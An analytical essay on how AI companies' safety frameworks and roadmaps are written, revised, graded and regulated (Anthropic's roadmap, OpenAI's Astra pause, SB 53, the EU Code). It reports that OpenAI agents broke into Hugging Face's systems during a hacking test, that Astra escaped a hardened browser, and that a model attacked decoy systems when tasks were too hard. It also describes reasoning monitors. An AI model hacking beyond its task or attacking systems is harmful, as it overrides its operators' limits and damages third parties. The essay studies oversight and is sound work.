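Anthropic grades itself. It also redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers, who could use a detailed list of unfinished security work. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how hard some of the goals are.

Anthropic's other assessments of itself are a reason for caution. Its first Risk Report came out in February, the same month as the first roadmap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged the report's survey of how people used the models to be little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic later found that the report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor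 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low, though it thinks the omission is very unlikely to have caused real harm.

The roadmap did not include those platforms either. Anthropic was working on a better way to find holes in its filters while a large volume of conversations ran without any. It could meet every roadmap goal and still miss this kind of danger.

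The policy provides some outside checks, but they barely cover the roadmap's goals. About once a year a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. The review excludes substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that Anthropic maintains a roadmap but not that the jailbreak system works. The evaluators now working inside the company may provide a better check, since all full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap and people with similar access presumably can too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments but did not mention grading the roadmap.

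### Did the roadmap change what Anthropic did?

Even an accurate record of finished goals would not show that the roadmap caused the work. Anthropic sells models that need effective classifiers, so it had good reason to build a faster way to test them regardless of the roadmap. It had long argued for regulation and would probably have published policy proposals anyway. The two October goals followed commitments that its chief executive had already announced. In September, Amodei had called for embedded evaluators and for governments and industry to control the pace of AI.

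The roadmap most plausibly made a difference to the check on model outputs. That check guards against an attack that may be years away, and few customers were likely to ask for it. The February goal required Anthropic to pick an ambitious project within six weeks, and by October signing was running on all its internal model traffic. Records from before February would show whether the security team had already planned the work.

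Anthropic's decision to move the date for the isolated environment clearly shifted resources, but from one safety goal to another. The roadmap was meant to help safety work compete with commercial priorities, but Anthropic does not describe putting a goal ahead of a product or a commercial deadline in any of the log's twelve entries.

Anthropic did give something up in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei had postponed training the next model from November to January to improve its weight security and alignment. (This may be separate from the six-week delay in releasing a model.) Security and alignment are both roadmap areas, though by then the roadmap no longer had an alignment goal. Amodei presented the delay as holding the company to a higher standard, and the published accounts do not connect it with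 any roadmap goal.

### The goals due next

In the roadmap, Anthropic also wrote that its AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November it declared that its AI had reached that level. It had finished the security projects, the jailbreak search and the proposals for policymakers. It had not finished the records of AI development or the automated investigation of attacks, and it had dropped the alignment goal after completing part of it.

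Those two unfinished goals are due on 1 January 2027. One is a system that investigates coordinated misuse with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. The other is headed "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state", which Anthropic could claim to have done after almost any progress. The text under the heading is more demanding and describes comprehensive central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and misconduct by staff or AI systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic proposed a public measure of how well people oversee its AI agents and gave its current figures. Comparing those figures with later ones would test the goal better than another entry in the log.

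The security upgrade due in July 2027 is the largest goal. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, but does not define the phrase. If the list had 30 items, the company might reasonably claim success with 20 or with 27. In October it expanded the goal to include physical security at its data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own. This made the goal more ambitious, but Anthropic did not change the date.

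Neither of the two policy proposals seems to have appeared by 5 December, but Anthropic had published material on both subjects. The proposal on embedded evaluators, due on 15 December, must cover how governments can support them, including who pays them, what access they need and how they stay independent. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for access and no settled system of funding. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei included embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI among his five principles for legislation. Anthropic could count that essay towards both goals, much as it counted the Advanced AI Framework in July, though an outline of principles would do little to settle the question of funding.

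The goal on pace, due on 15 January, is easier to meet, because Anthropic can either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to. It appears to be working on a proposal. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer responds to a suggestion from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers set common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, but warned that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within such a limit while its models became much more capable.

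## Safety commitments across the industry, and the laws built on them

Anthropic set the dates on its own roadmap. The first deadline that several AI developers shared came from a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

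The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) each promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, check how close their models were to that point, and explain how they would stay below it. If they could not do so, they would not develop or release the model. Anthropic had made a similar if-then commitment in 2023, and now Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made one too.

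Each company set its own thresholds, though, and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and nobody could enforce the promise. But two clauses helped outsiders check on the companies. Under one, it should be possible to tell whether a company has breached a threshold. Under the other, a company that changes its approach must explain the change publicly.

### Who published a framework

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B-minus for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

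Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework, so the watchdog was applying a strict standard. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version in August 2025. The draft set specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds, and the August version left those thresholds out.

Four more companies joined the commitments later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, nineteen months after Seoul, twelve of them (60%) had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology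 Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The other two must be IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul and are missing from METR's list. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and her colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency.

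Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best provision any of the twelve had already written would score 54%. That figure is more informative than the companies' own scores, because an AI company could hardly be expected to match the documentation of a nuclear operator.

The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They were weak on outside checks, and no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

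The scores have two limits. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. More importantly, the scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A company could also manage its risks well and write little about it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that independent reviewers should check whether companies follow their own frameworks, because outsiders can seldom tell these cases apart. At the time, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews.

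### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tracked how these commitments later changed. He collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, from seven companies, one commitment at a time.

He found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The same revisions added 173 new commitments. If we count each of those as a strengthening, the 230 changes make up 48% of the total. Neither figure is quite right, because a new promise to hold a workshop doesn't make up for the loss of a promise to stop training.

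Zhu also checked whether each company's account of its revision told readers about each change. In 30% of cases the account gave no hint of the change. In another 34% it mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, used to set its threshold for automated AI research at a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling of the 2020–24 rate of progress. It removed the doubling and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their policies, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, though the Seoul text had called for one.

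Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding, and other language models did most of the checking. No second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% figure is uncertain. Their codes matched much more often on which changes were weakenings.

### Four frameworks side by side

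The table compares the 2025 versions that Stelling and her colleagues scored.

| Company | Threshold | If a model crosses it | How the company can loosen the rule | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Staff write a case that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body reviews it | It can justify a release by the small risk it adds to that of rivals' models | 20% |
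| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too | It can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | 33% |
| Meta | Model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development | The threshold no longer applies once other tools enable the same scenario | 21% |
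| xAI | Specific thresholds in the draft, gone from the August 2025 version | A list of steps, most of them optional | "May" replaced "would" in many of the promises | 16% |

Under Meta's rule, if a rival releases a model that could help someone carry out the catastrophe, an equally dangerous Meta model no longer "uniquely" enables it, and Meta may proceed.

Google DeepMind's rule can loosen step by step. If companies release models in turn, and each allows its model to be 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already available, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without any company breaking its rule. OpenAI's clause is harder to use quietly, because the company promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

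A single company has a reasonable case for such a clause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. But when most of the leading companies have such clauses, each company's standard depends on the least careful of them.

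Three of the four have since revised their frameworks. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind's next version strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta added 57 commitments in 2026. xAI's June 2026 version strengthened ten and weakened 24.

### OpenAI and the "Critical" threshold

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the highest threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

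OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, met this threshold. The next day it announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. It would run the rest in isolated environments, with monitors reading the model's reasoning. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, OpenAI acted without waiting for a clear result. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause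 possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes some of the burdens of safety commitments. The company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Its new monitors used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored, so a model running on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring. Staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

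OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. In expert tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. While attacking 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, it also found and used two unreported ones.

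The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with an attack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. It also tested whether the models would attack decoy systems when their assigned task was too hard. Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though a capable model may also be better at noticing a decoy.

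The clearance came 26 days after the first doubt. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for the safeguards and decided that it had met the standard. Its announcements did not include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI did limit the release, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

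This is still good evidence that a written threshold changed a decision, because OpenAI had published the rule before it had the model, and the pause began the day after the test result. But the company was also under other pressure. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models Critical, so the break-in came from models below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause that no threshold required, and it has promised to revise the framework.

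### Publishing, following and keeping a framework

OpenAI also had a legal reason to follow its framework in August, unlike Anthropic a year earlier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

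The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the definition covers only harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also cause the harm in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

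Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months, large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the National Law Review. Only the attorney general can sue (McGuireWoods, 2025), and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the framework duty covers.

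So SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but allows the company to change it. For example, a company might promise to pause when a model reaches a certain threshold. If a model reaches the threshold on 1 March and the company carries on, the company has broken the law. If the company instead deletes the promise on 28 February and publishes the new text with its reasons by 30 March, it can argue that it has complied. A court might object to the timing, but the duty to publish reasons does not require the reasons to be good.

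A company can also choose which document its legal duty applies to. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its better-known policy. Zhu found that the company had moved its promises about security audits from the policy into that document without connecting the two in its account of the revision. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the published list of changes against them.

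New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law follows California's approach, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

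The European Union's AI Act goes further, imposing duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to Zhu, signatories must reassess their framework at least once a year, explain how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

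| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and give it to the AI Office |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it unchanged | No, but publish changes and reasons within 30 days | No | No, but report changes within five business days |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria |
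| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Even in Europe, the company writes the criteria it uses to judge its own model. But the AI Office can question those criteria, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would cost a large company far more than California's $1 million fine.

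Requiring companies to give reasons for changes has not made them more open about what they change. Among the revisions Zhu traced, readers could not fully identify 60% of the changes from the company's account in those published before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in later ones. He proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would be enough. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but did not for the revision that dropped the pause.

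SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. By that standard, the law could succeed without stopping any releases, provided the reports are informative and state officials read them.

### The first enforcement

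SB 53's first serious test was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which the law did not cover, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law's definition of catastrophic risk probably explains this, since an AI system can hack a company without human oversight and still cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

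California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

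If Pho is right about the law's reach, the case must rest at least partly on older laws against deceiving or endangering the public. Those older laws may matter more to AI developers than SB 53, because they apply to what a company did and said, whatever its framework contained. But the suit was only three weeks old in early December, and no court had ruled on it.

### The White House Accord

The federal government chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline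 for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards exist, so the first auditors may have to start by checking each company against its own rules. Both deadlines are at least easy to check, because each requires a definite step, such as hiring an auditor.

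In 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments on testing and security from the leading AI developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those commitments. They averaged just over 50% overall, but only 17% on protecting the weights of their models. Disclosure is an imperfect measure of security because companies have good reasons to keep details of their defenses private, but an auditor with access could examine those defenses directly.

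### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic compares the six METR employees now working at the company to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

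This is a real change from 2025, when none of the twelve frameworks contained a promise not to interfere with outside findings. But METR has less authority than bank examiners, who work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a critical report but cannot order changes, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Redactions have already limited what readers learn from METR's work at Anthropic.

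Still, embedded evaluators with access to internal messages could find out whether anyone at a company consulted its framework before a release. The laws don't give regulators this information, since reading a framework only tells them what the company promised.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

If companies loosen their rules because of rivals, a limit that applies to all of them would remove that reason. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, such as ways for countries to check on one another. The signatories, who included Amodei, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

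Anthropic has asked for more government power over AI than other developers have. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block dangerous releases and impose penalties that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic has supported state transparency laws like SB 53, but it thinks transparency alone is no longer enough. In November, Amodei also proposed speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

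On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement among AI developers, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would set a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

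Pachocki suggested measuring such a limit in perplexity, which turns pretraining loss into a number that is easier to interpret. Suppose a model reads four words in turn and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the correct next words. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models score lower, and a perfect one would score 1. A limit might forbid companies to train models with a perplexity below some figure until they could show that they understood and controlled the models they already had.

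Perplexity is attractive because developers already measure it, and it falls fairly predictably as they use more data and computing. But Kaplan pointed out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. He also objected that it is easy to game, since a company might train a model to predict the test text badly. He warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in July.

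An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless a government approved it, and it would not bind companies that refused to join. The law Amodei proposes would avoid both problems within the United States, but Congress would have to pass it first. Kaplan offered to collaborate, but by 5 December the two companies had not announced a limit that either would observe.
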